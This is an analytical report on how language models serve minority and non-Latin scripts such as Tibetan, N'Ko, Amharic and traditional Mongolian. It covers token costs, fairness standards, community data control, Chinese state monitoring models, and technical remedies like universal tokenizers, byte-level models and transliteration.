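| Texts compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase in one script | 0.54 |
| Sentence in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in two scripts | 0.28 |
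| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

If each text activates 100 features, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 73 are the same, and 0.28 means about 44. Changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. From the smallest model (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the overlap rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for identical sentences and fell from 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated ones. A small model like the one in the Persian experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how well large models connect scripts.

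Shared features do not guarantee that a model can recall in Latin script a fact it learned in Cyrillic. The study did not test whether the models could recall facts, or whether the shared features affected their answers. It also covered only one family of models.

Serbian is close to the easiest case, because a model's training data is likely to contain the same names, news and phrases in both scripts. The result shows that a model can link two scripts to the same concepts even when they don't share tokens, so separate tokens cannot fully explain a failure in Tibetan. But Tibetan has no second script with a large supply of text. A model has to connect it to Chinese or English, which are different languages, and has far less text to learn the connection from.

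The Manding languages are closer to Serbian in that people write them in Latin letters as well as N'Ko, but text in them is scarce in either script.

Mongolian is a better test of whether models can use what they learn in a script with plentiful training text when they work in one with little. GPT-5.1 almost certainly trained on a good deal of Cyrillic Mongolian, but its very low scores in the traditional script suggest that the Cyrillic text helped little. Gemini 3 Flash scored much higher, but it may have trained on more text in the traditional script.

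## When is unequal coverage unfair, and do communities always want more?

If a model can use only part of its knowledge when someone writes in Tibetan, the obvious remedy is to train it on more Tibetan text. That leaves open whether anyone owes this to Tibetans, and whether Tibetans want every developer to have the text. Anyone who calls unequal coverage unfair has to say who is worse off, how, and what someone else should have done about it.

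### Four complaints

One complaint is that some people pay more for the same service. Anyone can check this by counting tokens, and the counts for Amharic and N'Ko leave little doubt. The difference is unfair only if users should not have to bear it. A company can reply that extra tokens need extra computing, so it is only passing on a real cost. That answers a charge of overcharging, but developers chose the token list that splits Amharic text into so many tokens, and Amharic writers had no say in it.

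Another complaint is that unequal coverage gives some people worse service. Benchmarks that ask a model the same questions in several languages provide direct evidence of this. The harm depends on a person's alternatives, so it is greater for a grandparent who reads only Tibetan than for a bilingual Tibetan student who can ask again in Chinese.

Some people object that a model describes their world through another community's text. This objection holds only if the model's default answers come from that community's writing. The evidence for this is good for Taiwanese vocabulary but thin for Kazakh, where it rests on 25 questions. Lower prices and better accuracy would not solve the problem, because a model could be cheap and fluent in Arabic-script Kazakh and still assume that a reader in Xinjiang pays in tenge, Kazakhstan's currency.

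The most serious complaint, and the hardest to prove, is that models push people towards a dominant script or language. Proving it would require showing that people switch because the model serves them badly, that they would rather have kept their own script, and that the switch lasts or spreads to their other writing. Most of what researchers have written about this is prediction.

### Have models changed how people write?

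Keyboards have influenced which script people type in. Early phones handled Arabic script badly, so many Arabic speakers typed in Latin letters and digits, a practice called Arabizi. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers in 2025, long after Arabic keyboards had become common. Across the five countries with enough replies, more people said their use of Arabizi had fallen than said it had risen. Some still preferred it, often because it was faster or saved them from switching keyboards. The researchers recruited people through social media and research mailing lists, so the replies do not represent whole countries.

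Google's keyboard developers saw a similar workaround in Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad. Some Kanuri speakers typed the digit 3 for the letter ə, which English keyboards lack. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019) adds that people may come to prefer spellings that began this way. If they do, it is hard to say later whether anyone was wronged.

The best evidence on chatbots concerns language rather than script. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English tended to exceed the estimated share of the population that knows English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally lower. Most languages in which models averaged below about 65% on a knowledge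 test were used less than a hundredth as much as English, and African languages hardly appeared.

This is consistent with people turning to English because the chatbot was poor in their own language, but regular chatbot users in 2024 were probably better educated than their neighbours, and so more likely to know English anyway. Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim, and they note that models have improved since.

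*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and Papiamentu, a Creole (spelled Papiamento in Aruba). In Curaçao, 79% of people speak mainly Papiamentu at home. Yet English dominated both of the students' short conversations with a chatbot. Papiamentu and Spanish together made up 15% of messages about university life and 24% of messages about local food and culture. The students reported being at least as comfortable switching languages with the chatbot as with a person. Universities on the islands teach largely in English, so habit could explain much of the result.

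The evidence that AI changes how people write within one language is firmer. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, in which AI suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words GPT-4.1 overuses have become more common in news writing, while comparable words have not. Journalists may be publishing passages that a model wrote, so this does not show that their own vocabulary has changed. Neither study measured whether people changed the script they write in.

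In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) uses Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, to explain how researchers could properly test whether poor model performance makes speakers switch to another language. They would need to study people who can and want to use a minority language, and show that these people switch more often when the model performs worse, after accounting for their fluency, the task and their earlier preferences. Chang presents this as a hypothesis and treats existing studies as evidence that the mechanism is plausible, not as proof that it has caused any language to decline.

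Such a test would also have to separate the effects of chatbots from those of stronger pressures, such as the loss of schooling in a language. A good Tibetan chatbot will do little for a child who never learned to read Tibetan at school. Chinese government policies have reduced or ended teaching in minority languages, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

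### One budget, four standards of fairness

Even with perfect evidence, a funder with $10 million in public money for two languages would have to decide what counts as a fair division.

- Language A has 8 million speakers. Models answer 60% of test questions correctly in it, and a text costs 1.5 times as much as in English.
- Language B has 2 million speakers. Accuracy is 50%, and a text costs 4 times as much as in English.

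Each $1 million spent on new text and training raises accuracy by 2 points in either language. The average speaker's use of the service would cost $1 a year at English prices. Covering the extra cost would take 8 million speakers × $0.50 = $4 million for A and 2 million speakers × $3 = $6 million for B.

| Standard | Spent on A | Spent on B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost | $4 million | $6 million | English prices in both; accuracy stays at 60% and 50% |
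| Equal accuracy | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | 65% in both |
| Guaranteed minimum of 60% | nothing | $5 million | 60% in both; $5 million left over |
| In proportion to speakers | $8 million | $2 million | 76% in A, 54% in B |

Equal accuracy costs 12 times as much per speaker in B as in A. Spending in proportion to the number of speakers gives each person the same amount but widens the accuracy gap from 10 points to 22. In practice, it would disadvantage small languages even more, because a keyboard or a test set costs about as much to make for 200,000 people as for 20 million.

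*Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) uses a strict form of the equal-accuracy standard, defining fairness as zero variance in a model's error across languages. A model that is equally bad in every language would count as fair. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) discusses a rule from the philosopher John Rawls that avoids this problem by making the worst-off as well off as possible. In the example, Rawls's rule also leads to 65% in both languages. But if accuracy in B could never rise above 58%, strict equality would require lowering accuracy in A, while Rawls's rule would allow the remaining $6 million to be spent raising it to 72%.

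Averages hide a similar choice. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) scores a model over many languages with a weight that depends on the number of native speakers, n:

overall score = sum of (nᵏ × score in the language) ÷ sum of nᵏ

With k = 1 every speaker counts equally, and with k = 0 every language does. In the example, spending in proportion to speakers scores 71.6 when speakers count equally and 65 when languages do. Equal accuracy scores 65 either way. A better average can come with more inequality. In the study's own results, one method of getting a model to decline questions it can't answer scored higher than another on both averages, but its results were less even across languages.

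For hospital messages or benefit claims, a guaranteed minimum accuracy seems the easiest standard to defend, because a service that falls below some level is dangerous no matter how well it works in other languages. Somebody still has to set that minimum, and one that is safe for translating a menu may be unsafe for a prescription.

All these standards assume that people want what the funder is distributing. *Measuring justice in machine learning* questions this with the example of predictive text for African American English. Speakers might find more accurate suggestions convenient, or stereotyping and insulting. In the evaluation it discusses, participants judged the suggestions as if they spoke African American English, but nobody had recorded whether they did.

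### Are some languages simply harder to model?

If some languages are harder for any model to learn, unequal results may be nobody's fault. Two studies from 2018, one of 21 languages and the other of 50, gave this idea some support by linking models' errors to how many forms a word can take. A Finnish noun, for example, has dozens of forms, so each one appears less often in training data than an English noun does.

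In a January 2026 survey of this research, Shani and colleagues conclude that most gaps between languages come from design choices. Having many word forms causes trouble mainly when a tokenizer cuts words at arbitrary points, so the same ending looks different from one word to the next. The gaps shrink when researchers cut words at meaningful boundaries or give each language the same amount of content instead of the same number of tokens. If a model is too small, training it on very different languages can also make them interfere with each other.

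Writing systems themselves may still make some difference. Arabic and Hebrew writers usually leave out short vowels, for instance, and inconsistent spelling splits the examples of a word among several forms. Models that read bytes without a tokenizer still have to process longer sequences in some scripts, but that length depends on UTF-8, which people designed and could in principle replace.

The survey's conclusion is least secure for languages like Tibetan and N'Ko. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that standard test sets may underrepresent languages with very little text. They also count the amount of training data as a design choice. A developer can choose a different tokenizer, but can't train on 100 GB of good Tibetan text if nobody has written or collected it.

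Even if a language were shown to be harder for language models, that would not settle who should pay the extra cost. Delivering a letter to a mountain village costs more than delivering one across a city, yet many postal services charge the same for both. Equal accuracy would cost more for a harder language, which is a reason to consider guaranteeing a minimum level of accuracy instead.

### Small markets and public money

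Companies can also reply that small markets do not repay the cost of serving them. Ryan and colleagues give this explanation for why Chinese commercial models are weak in minority languages. The country's 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans together make up little more than 1% of its population, and not all of them read their own language.

The same reasoning can influence public funders. A mathematician told Antonijević Ubois that her team ranked among the top candidates for a Serbian government grant in 2021 and 2022 but received nothing. Reviewers objected that Serbian was a small language and that everyone worked in English. The team won funding in 2023. The mathematician compares language technology to electricity and the internet, which a country needs whether or not each connection makes a profit.

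This comparison has some support in economics. Any number of developers can use the same corpus or font without using it up. A company that pays for one and publishes it also helps its rivals, so companies will tend not to fund some whose total benefit would exceed their cost. Market size is also a poor measure of need. Amharic has many speakers, but most have little money to spend on software.

The case for public funding is weaker where nearly everyone reads a second language well, because each speaker then gains less. Serbia is a poor example of this, since its courts and hospitals work in Serbian. Several specialists Antonijević Ubois interviewed also said that public bodies need models hosted in Serbia for data security.

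### Is "low-resource" a colonial label?

Researchers usually call languages with little digital text "low-resource". Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, argue that the term makes the shortage sound like a defect of the language, when institutions decided which languages would get keyboards, encodings and archives. They prefer "systematically under-resourced". In their account, colonial governments ranked languages, missionaries treated them as objects to collect, and AI companies now take data and labour from formerly colonised regions and sell the resulting products back to those regions.

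Khanna and Li compared 7,613 languages on two scales. One combines a language's number of speakers with how securely it passes to children, and the other measures its presence in web pages, Wikipedia, datasets and archives. About 2,000 languages are above the median on the first scale and below it on the second. Khanna and Li call these languages "Invisible Giants" and would prioritize them over small endangered languages for investment in digital tools, because more people would benefit at once.

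The paper describes these 2,000 languages as having millions of speakers, but only about 400 languages have even one million, so this cannot be true of most of them. About half of all languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers, so a language needs only about 10,000 to be above the median.

The evidence for colonialism as the cause is also incomplete. Khanna and Li describe a statistical test of whether colonial history predicts a weak digital presence, allowing for population and region, but report no results from it. The affected languages are mostly in formerly colonised regions, which also tend to be poorer and came online later. Amharic is badly covered too, although Italy occupied Ethiopia for only about five years and Amharic has long been a language of its government. Khanna and Li also argue that poor models discourage people from writing online, which leaves less text for the next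 model. They acknowledge that they have no data over time, so this remains untested.

*Digitally-disadvantaged languages* (Zaugg, Hossain and Molloy, 2022) is stronger on decisions than on statistics. It points out that early editions of Unicode gave priority to national and commercially viable scripts. Political power also shaped the scripts themselves, though that power was not always Western. The Soviet Union, for example, imposed Cyrillic on Kazakh.

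The colonial critique matters in practice because collecting more text would not be enough to address it. Khanna and Li want speakers to control the datasets as well as share in the profits.

### Scripts that people may not want online

Some communities have reasons to keep their writing offline. Tim Brookes, who founded the Endangered Alphabets Project, thinks digitisation is generally good but argues against doing it everywhere. In *Of Course We Should Digitize Every Minority Script*, he writes that at least a dozen endangered scripts are sacred and that writing in them is itself a sacred act. In south-western China, shamans teach the Dongba script only to their disciples, sometimes to just one. Each shaman has his own version, so anyone making a standard font would have to choose among them. Dongba characters have already appeared in a Starbucks logo in Lijiang.

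Other scripts are used in performances. On the Indonesian island of Flores, specialists use the Lota Ende script to write mournful poems about a boy's life, which they recite at his circumcision. In Kenya, two poets compete in riddles known as Gĩcandĩ, reading from symbols carved on a gourd that they also play as an instrument. A file containing only the symbols would leave out most of what they mean to the people who use them.

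A community may also have more urgent needs. Brookes describes a conversation between an app developer and representatives of a minority community in the Philippines, who said their priorities were land rights and community development.

These examples come from an opinion column and concern scripts with few users or special purposes. They are a poor argument against supporting Tibetan or Ethiopic, which have religious roots but which people also use for text messages and news. They do show why a developer should ask a community before supporting its script. A shaman and a young person who wants to learn the script could give different answers.

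### Who controls language data?

A community can want technology and still refuse to give its data away. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of Māori speech from volunteers in 2018 and used it to build its own speech recogniser. It declined to hand the recordings to outside companies. Others can use its data only under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, which requires that the work benefit Māori people. Māori uses the Latin alphabet, but the same approach could work for recordings or manuscripts in any script.

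Copyright gives communities little control over whether models train on their language. It protects the author of a particular text, and no one holds copyright in a language. A licence like Te Hiku's can cover recordings that the community has made itself, but not web pages that crawlers have already copied. If the licence keeps general-purpose models from training on the recordings, those models will probably stay worse at Māori than they could be.

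Zaugg and colleagues warn that the smaller a corpus is, the more likely it is to expose an individual. In a language with a few thousand writers, the name of a village and one family detail may be enough to identify someone. For reasons like this, they say a fair policy should allow communities to refuse digital support.

### Surveillance, and China's stated purposes

Poor coverage can protect people by accident. China's online censorship models work mainly in Chinese, so they cannot filter much of what people post in Uyghur or Tibetan. According to Ryan and colleagues, the Chinese state is funding models that could filter posts in these languages.

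Their main example is a national laboratory that the Ministry of Education established in 2023 at Minzu University in Beijing. It develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its website lists monitoring online opinion among its research priorities and describes a planned platform for "public-opinion prevention and control". The stated reason is that people spread false information to damage ethnic unity, so monitoring is necessary for national stability. The laboratory also intends to analyse opinion in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

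These are the laboratory's own descriptions of its aims, so they are good evidence of intent, but they do not show how well the system works or whether the police have used it against anyone. Ryan and colleagues call their evidence partial because China discloses so little. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, paid for their study.

Chinese officials and state media give other purposes for minority-language AI. DeepZang, a Tibetan model launched in Lhasa in March 2026, offers conversation, translation and speech-to-text. *DeepZang, first AI model in Tibetan language, unveiled* (Guo and Palden Nyima, China Daily, 2026) presents it as a tool for education and public services. Xinhua's *Xizang Story* (2025) describes earlier software that lets people use Tibetan for tasks such as registering at a hospital. These are real benefits, but a model that understands a patient's question in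 Tibetan can also sort Tibetan posts by political opinion.

*Deepzang*, by the advocacy group International Campaign for Tibet, quotes Chinese state media on a third purpose, to "prevent the dissemination of distorted ideologies and values". When the group put questions to DeepZang in Tibetan, DeepZang answered that Tibet had been part of China since ancient times. On several other subjects, including the self-immolation protests, it told the user to ask about "legally compliant content". More coverage can therefore improve service in a script while giving speakers more reason to complain that a model presents another group's account of the world.

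Tibetans have reacted differently to DeepZang. Passang (2026), in *DeepZang, Monlam Think, and the Future of Tibetan AI*, writes that the model is, on its face, "a welcome and necessary development". Some users on Chinese social media praised it as a breakthrough, while others complained about the price and poor translations. In Dharamsala, India, a centre led by the monk Geshe Lobsang Monlam has run its own Tibetan AI service since 2023, which China blocks. Both sides want Tibetan AI, but they disagree about who should build it and what it should be allowed to discuss.

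Keeping Tibetan text out of public corpora would do little to stop state monitoring. Xinhua's *Tibetan large language foundation model launched in Lhasa* (2025) says that another model, SunshineGLM, trained on about 28.8 billion tokens of Tibetan data, at least eight times what the Tibetan text in DCAD-2000 could supply. State-backed developers evidently have far more text than the public does, so withholding public text would probably hurt independent developers more.

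The balance could be different for a smaller community whose language data no government has yet collected, because publishing a large corpus might make monitoring affordable. Such a community can still decide what to do with private messages, recordings of elders and ritual texts that have never been online, but it can't easily withdraw them once someone has copied them.

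## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

The remedies differ in price and in who can carry them out. A community that wants its script in language models can produce text itself, but only a developer can choose the model's tokenizer or decide how much Amharic, for example, goes into the training data.

### Text that speakers produce

In 2023 there was no usable machine translation for N'Ko. *Machine Translation for Nko* (Doumbouya, Diané and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team of N'Ko speakers and computer scientists from Guinea, New York and Stanford University set out to supply the missing text. They built a program called Fria||el, which shows translators one sentence at a time on a phone or computer and keeps working if the internet drops. One person translates the sentence and two others check it in turn. If either changes anything, a fourth person makes a final check.

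Translators could see each sentence in several languages of their choice, such as Bambara, Arabic and English, and said this made the work easier. Earlier projects of this kind had mostly required translators to know English. The checkers caught mistakes specific to the script, such as Arabic commas in place of N'Ko ones, which have a different code point.

The team translated 2,009 sentences from FLORES and 6,193 from a similar collection, NLLB-Seed. Even this small amount took a lot of work:

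8,202 sentences × 3 or 4 people each ≈ 25,000 to 33,000 separate tasks

Community members also donated files, which gave the project 130,850 passages with translations and more than 3 million words of N'Ko without them.

The best English-to-N'Ko system trained on this material scored 30.83 on chrF++, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. It counts the sequences of one to six characters, and of one or two words, that the two translations share. If P is the share of the machine's sequences that also appear in the human translation, and R is the share of the human translation's sequences that the machine produced, the score is roughly:

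score = 100 × 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

A system with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.30 would score about 31. A translation identical to the reference scores 100, but a good one that uses different words can score far lower. Doumbouya and colleagues call their results modest.

The test sentences may matter more than the score, because nobody can measure progress in a language without them. Somide's N'Ko token counts, for example, depended on the N'Ko sentences in FLORES. In June 2024 Google added N'Ko to Google Translate, along with Punjabi in Shahmukhi. The project's data was public by then, but it is unclear whether Google used it. Support in Translate has not carried over to Google's Gemma 4, which still needs 8.7 times as many tokens per word in N'Ko as in English.

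In this project, N'Ko speakers decided what to translate and how to spell it. They released the results openly, so any company can use their work without paying for it.

### Further training on a small corpus

Text helps only if someone trains a model on it. CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, reports that 597 languages in Africa and Asia have solid data but fewer than three AI models each.

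The usual way to use a small corpus is to continue training an existing model. Zhang and colleagues did this with MC², their corpus of Tibetan, Uyghur, Arabic-script Kazakh and traditional Mongolian. They first added 3,000 new tokens for each language, because the models' token lists had hardly any for these languages. XLM-RoBERTa's list, for instance, had three Tibetan tokens and five Mongolian. They also mixed in Chinese and English text so that the models would not lose their ability in those languages.

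They then taught XLM-RoBERTa to sort articles into ten topics using only Chinese examples, and tested it on articles in the minority languages. The table shows its accuracy with and without the extra training. CINO is an earlier model trained on an unpublished corpus three times the size of MC².

| Model | Tibetan | Uyghur | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 32.3% | 86.3% | 35.8% | 43.5% |
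| XLM-RoBERTa with MC² | 52.6% | 87.7% | 40.3% | 72.6% |
| CINO | 55.9% | 88.0% | 42.0% | 62.4% |

Mongolian gained 29 points and Tibetan 20. Uyghur barely changed, since XLM-RoBERTa's training data already included it. Kazakh gained less than 5 points even though MC² has about as much Kazakh as Mongolian, so the same amount of text does not produce the same improvement in every language.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger model, a Chinese-English version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. It sorted 36.9% of articles correctly from a few examples, while three other multilingual models scored between 9% and 10%, about the same as guessing. Part of this lead could come from the original Llama model rather than the corpus, because the researchers do not give its score before the extra training. The XLM-RoBERTa results are better evidence of the corpus's effect, since they compare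 the same model before and after the extra training.

Neither result amounts to a useful assistant. The Llama model gave exactly the right answer to only 3.8% of questions about Tibetan passages. Still, a university team got these results with public text and open models, and anyone can download the corpus. People who use ChatGPT or Claude benefit only if OpenAI or Anthropic chooses to train on it.

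### Choosing a better tokenizer at the start

Adding tokens later is awkward because the model has to learn what they stand for. A developer can instead train the tokenizer on many languages from the start, including some that the model will barely see at first. Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) tested this at the AI company Cohere in *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*.

Researchers divided 62 languages into three groups (European, Asian, and Middle Eastern and Indic) and trained models that each concentrated on one group. Some models used a tokenizer built only for their own group, and others used a "universal" tokenizer built for all 62 languages. All the tokenizers had 250,000 tokens. They then continued training every model on a mixture that included languages from the other two groups.

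The gain is measured by win rate, the share of the tested model's answers that another model judged better than a fixed reference answer.

| Model's main languages | Gain in win rate on added languages | English score, own tokenizer | English score, universal tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 19.9 points | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Asian | 17.8 points | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Middle Eastern and Indic | 18.9 points | 49.1 | 48.2 |

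The universal tokenizer lowered English scores by less than one point. The largest drop was 1.6 points, on a reading test in the main languages of the Middle Eastern and Indic model. Models with the universal tokenizer also learned the added languages more than eight times faster, which matters to a small team with little computing power.

The judge was Cohere's own Command A, but the universal tokenizer also did better on a translation test that did not use Command A. The models with the universal tokenizer had initially been trained on a little text in the added languages, which replaced 5% of the mixture that would otherwise have been English, but their advantage remained significant when the researchers left this text out.

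The gains were much smaller for seven languages that neither the tokenizer nor the first training had covered. The best of them, Kazakh, gained 5 points. A universal tokenizer thus mainly helps the languages on its list, and somebody at the company has to put N'Ko or Tibetan there. Abagyan and colleagues made room for less common scripts by grouping languages that share both a script and a family, and combining two weights for each language:

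share of tokenizer sample = (weight for available text × weight for group) ÷ sum of the same product over all languages

All languages in a group have the same group weight. Without this weight, the languages with the most text would make up most of the tokens. Treating every language equally worked slightly worse than this compromise, at least for European languages.

Longer token lists also make a model larger, because it stores a row of values for every token. In Llama 3.2 1B, each row has 2,048 values, so adding 3,000 tokens for one language would add about 6 million parameters to a model with just over a billion. That is a small increase, but doing the same for 100 languages would add 614 million parameters, making the model about 50% larger.

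### Repairing a finished model

A developer's choice of tokenizer is hard to undo, but Churchill and Skiena tried to improve one without retraining. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a single new token for each character it had split into pieces. For a script with three bytes per character, this can cut the token count to a third at best. Shan text takes about 15 times as many tokens as English with Llama 3's tokenizer, so it would still take at least five times as many.

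Each new token needs a row of values. The simplest method, averaging the rows of the old pieces, also worked best on average. To check the result, Churchill and Skiena compared the model's final internal values for the same sentences before and after the change. A similarity of 1 means nothing changed. Similarity averaged 0.81 over 12 languages and was 0.98 for Traditional Chinese, 0.87 for Hindi and 0.62 for Amharic.

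Averaging discards the order of the pieces, which may be one reason for the low Amharic score. The letter ላ (*la*) consists of bytes 225, 136 and 139, and ወ (*we*) of bytes 225, 139 and 136. If the old tokenizer split both into single bytes, the two new tokens would get the same values, and the model could no longer distinguish the letters.

Churchill and Skiena did not test whether the repaired model could still answer questions, and they warn that a similarity score means little by itself. The model may also not choose reliably between the new token and the old pieces when it writes. They suggest using the new tokens only for input, which would make questions cheaper but leave answers as slow and expensive as before. Only people with an open model can try the method, which excludes customers of closed models.

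### Models that read bytes

Another approach is to drop the token list and have the model read bytes. This covers every script, but the gap in length remains. The table shows the effect on a text of 100 English tokens and its Shan translation, assuming an English token averages 4.5 bytes. The ratios come from Petrov and colleagues.

| | Tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 450 |
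| Shan | 1,505 | 1,773 |
| Shan ÷ English | 15.05 | 3.94 |

The ratio falls by almost three-quarters, but only because the English text gets longer. The Shan text gets slightly longer too, so a Shan speaker would gain no speed. Byte-based models also need a way to shorten their input.

The Byte Latent Transformer, which Churchill and Skiena mention as a promising design, groups bytes into patches of varying length. A small model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins wherever the prediction is very uncertain. This saves computation on predictable text. However, a small model trained on little Tibetan would probably make uncertain predictions more often and split Tibetan into more patches, which could bring back part of the old disadvantage.

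MYTE, which Limisiewicz and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces UTF-8 with byte codes for common word parts, which an automatic method finds in each language. These codes were shorter than UTF-8 for all 99 languages tested, and the reduction was largest in non-Latin scripts. A developer would have to train a model on the new codes from the start, and a language outside the 99 would need its own list of word parts.

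There is little evidence on how well byte-based models understand these scripts. Zhang and colleagues tested one, Google's ByT5, which had no training in Tibetan. Its answers about Tibetan passages overlapped with the correct ones slightly more than did those of the Llama model trained on MC² (33.1 against 31.5 out of 100). But it sorted articles by topic no better than chance, so being able to read every byte of the script did not make up for the lack of training on Tibetan text.

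### Does adding small languages harm large ones?

A better tokenizer must be paired with training text in the languages it serves, and developers may worry that this text will displace text in other languages. Foroutan and colleagues found that increasing the number of training languages from 25 to 400 hardly affected how well a model predicted English text. They also found that the sampling method matters more than the number of languages.

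| Languages besides English | English test score, natural proportions | English test score, small languages boosted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 400 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

Adding languages made almost no difference in either column, but boosting the smaller ones coincided with a loss of 6 to 8 points in English. The researchers suggest that large related languages such as German and French help English, and that boosting small languages leaves less room for those languages. That cannot be the whole explanation, because with 25 languages the models predicted English text equally well under both methods. Giving small languages more weight may do more harm than the prediction errors indicate.

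Languages also compete for a fixed amount of training. With 100 billion tokens, errors in other languages began to rise once English exceeded about 40% of the text. When Foroutan and colleagues kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, English could reach 60% without increasing those errors. That meant training on 225 billion tokens instead of 90 billion, so a developer can avoid the trade-off by paying for about two and a half times as much training.

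A large language can help a small one written in the same script. In tests on ten languages written in Cyrillic, including Kazakh and Mongolian, a mixture of English and Russian as the main languages gave the lowest errors. No language as large as Russian is written in the Tibetan or N'Ko script. All these models had at most 3 billion parameters. Larger models have more capacity for small languages, so the losses could well be smaller in a commercial model.

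Apertus is the clearest example of a large model trained on as many languages as possible. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in over a thousand languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. The number of languages overstates how broad the training data is, because much of the text came from FineWeb2, which has only a handful of documents in many of its languages.

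Apertus has other advantages for minority communities. Its developers published how they assembled the training data, so N'Ko speakers can check how much of it is in N'Ko, which they cannot do with GPT-5. The developers also excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, so communities with their own sites had some say in whether their text was used.

### Converting text into a better-covered script

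All these remedies require training or modifying a model, whereas an app developer can add transliteration to any model without asking the company that made it. Suppose a Kazakh reader in Xinjiang types a question in Arabic letters. The app converts it to Cyrillic, sends it to the model, and converts the answer back. The reader never sees Cyrillic but benefits from the much larger amount of Kazakh text in that script.

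This works only if the conversion is accurate in both directions, as it is for Kazakh but not yet for Mongolian. Even a low error rate adds up. If a converter gets 98% of words right, the chance that a 20-word question comes through without a mistake is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

Converting text to another script also works better if the model was trained on the language in that script. The Wylie romanisation of Tibetan preserves the spelling, so a program can reliably convert it back. It turns བོད ("Tibet"), which takes nine bytes, into the three-byte *bod*. But far less everyday writing exists in Wylie than in Tibetan script, so conversion would save tokens without giving the model much more training text to draw on. An ordinary romanisation of Amharic can't be reliably converted back, because several Amharic letters now sound the same, so *selam* could come back as ሰላም or ሠላም.

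Romanisation, which converts text into Latin letters, helped older models a lot. In *When Being Unseen from mBERT Is Just the Beginning* (2021), Muller and colleagues found that it made small multilingual models better at Uyghur and some other languages. *RomanSetu* (2024) reports that romanising several Indian languages cut the number of tokens per word by half to three-quarters in Llama 2. After further training on romanised text, the model did at least as well as one that used the native scripts.

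Newer models have less to gain from romanisation in the larger Indian languages, because their tokenizers cover those scripts far better. On the Indian health messages, GPT-4o did better with text converted from Latin letters into the native script. Romanisation should help most where a model has almost no tokens for a script but has learned the language, or a close relative, from text in Latin letters. N'Ko might qualify, because people also write Manding languages in Latin letters, though N'Ko marks tone, which ordinary Latin spelling often leaves out. Nobody seems to have tested romanising N'Ko on a recent model.

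Even a perfect script converter gives readers text that another community wrote. Conversion is reasonable for someone who needs an answer today, but a company that counts it as full support has less reason to pay for text written by the readers' own community.

### Coalitions and their targets

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition to bring AI to people whose languages current models serve badly. According to the foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the coalition aims to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years. Its members plan to build open collections of language data, track progress with benchmarks, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy, consent and communities' control over their data.

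The coalition has 60 partners, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). The week before the launch, the Gates Foundation had committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming, but that money is not specifically for the coalition. The coalition's own statement gives no budget, and its governance was still undecided at the launch. A secretariat will track what each member has promised.

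The coalition includes the companies that choose tokenizers and training mixtures, whose participation the N'Ko translators could not secure by themselves. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic acknowledged that the company's products lag in many African languages. But a target based on the number of people favours large languages. The world's Tibetan and Uyghur speakers together make up about 0.5% of 3.4 billion, so the coalition could leave them out and still reach its goal. Its members include the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, which could advocate for Amharic, but no organisation based in China or Mongolia.

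The coalition's commitments to open licensing and community control of data may also conflict. An open licence makes data available to every developer, but a community may want to refuse some of them, as Te Hiku Media did with its Māori recordings. The Mozilla Data Collective, another coalition member, runs a platform where communities can share data on their own terms.

The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which belongs to the Gates coalition, works on what communities need before a company gets involved. In July 2026 it published a report on the "minimum viable dataset", meaning the least data a language needs for a given use. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* presents it as a guide with which communities can assess their position and choose their own goals. A draft from April had three levels, as Vergnolle (2026), in *MVD Progression Roadmap*, records:

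1. Search and discovery, including consistent spelling and a first presence online.
2. Tools such as translation and speech recognition.
3. Generative AI, including further training of language models.

A community could reasonably stop at the first level. Even that would be an advance for traditional Mongolian, whose text is unsearchable. The guide costs companies nothing and does not oblige them to do anything. CODI plans to turn it into a practical toolkit next.

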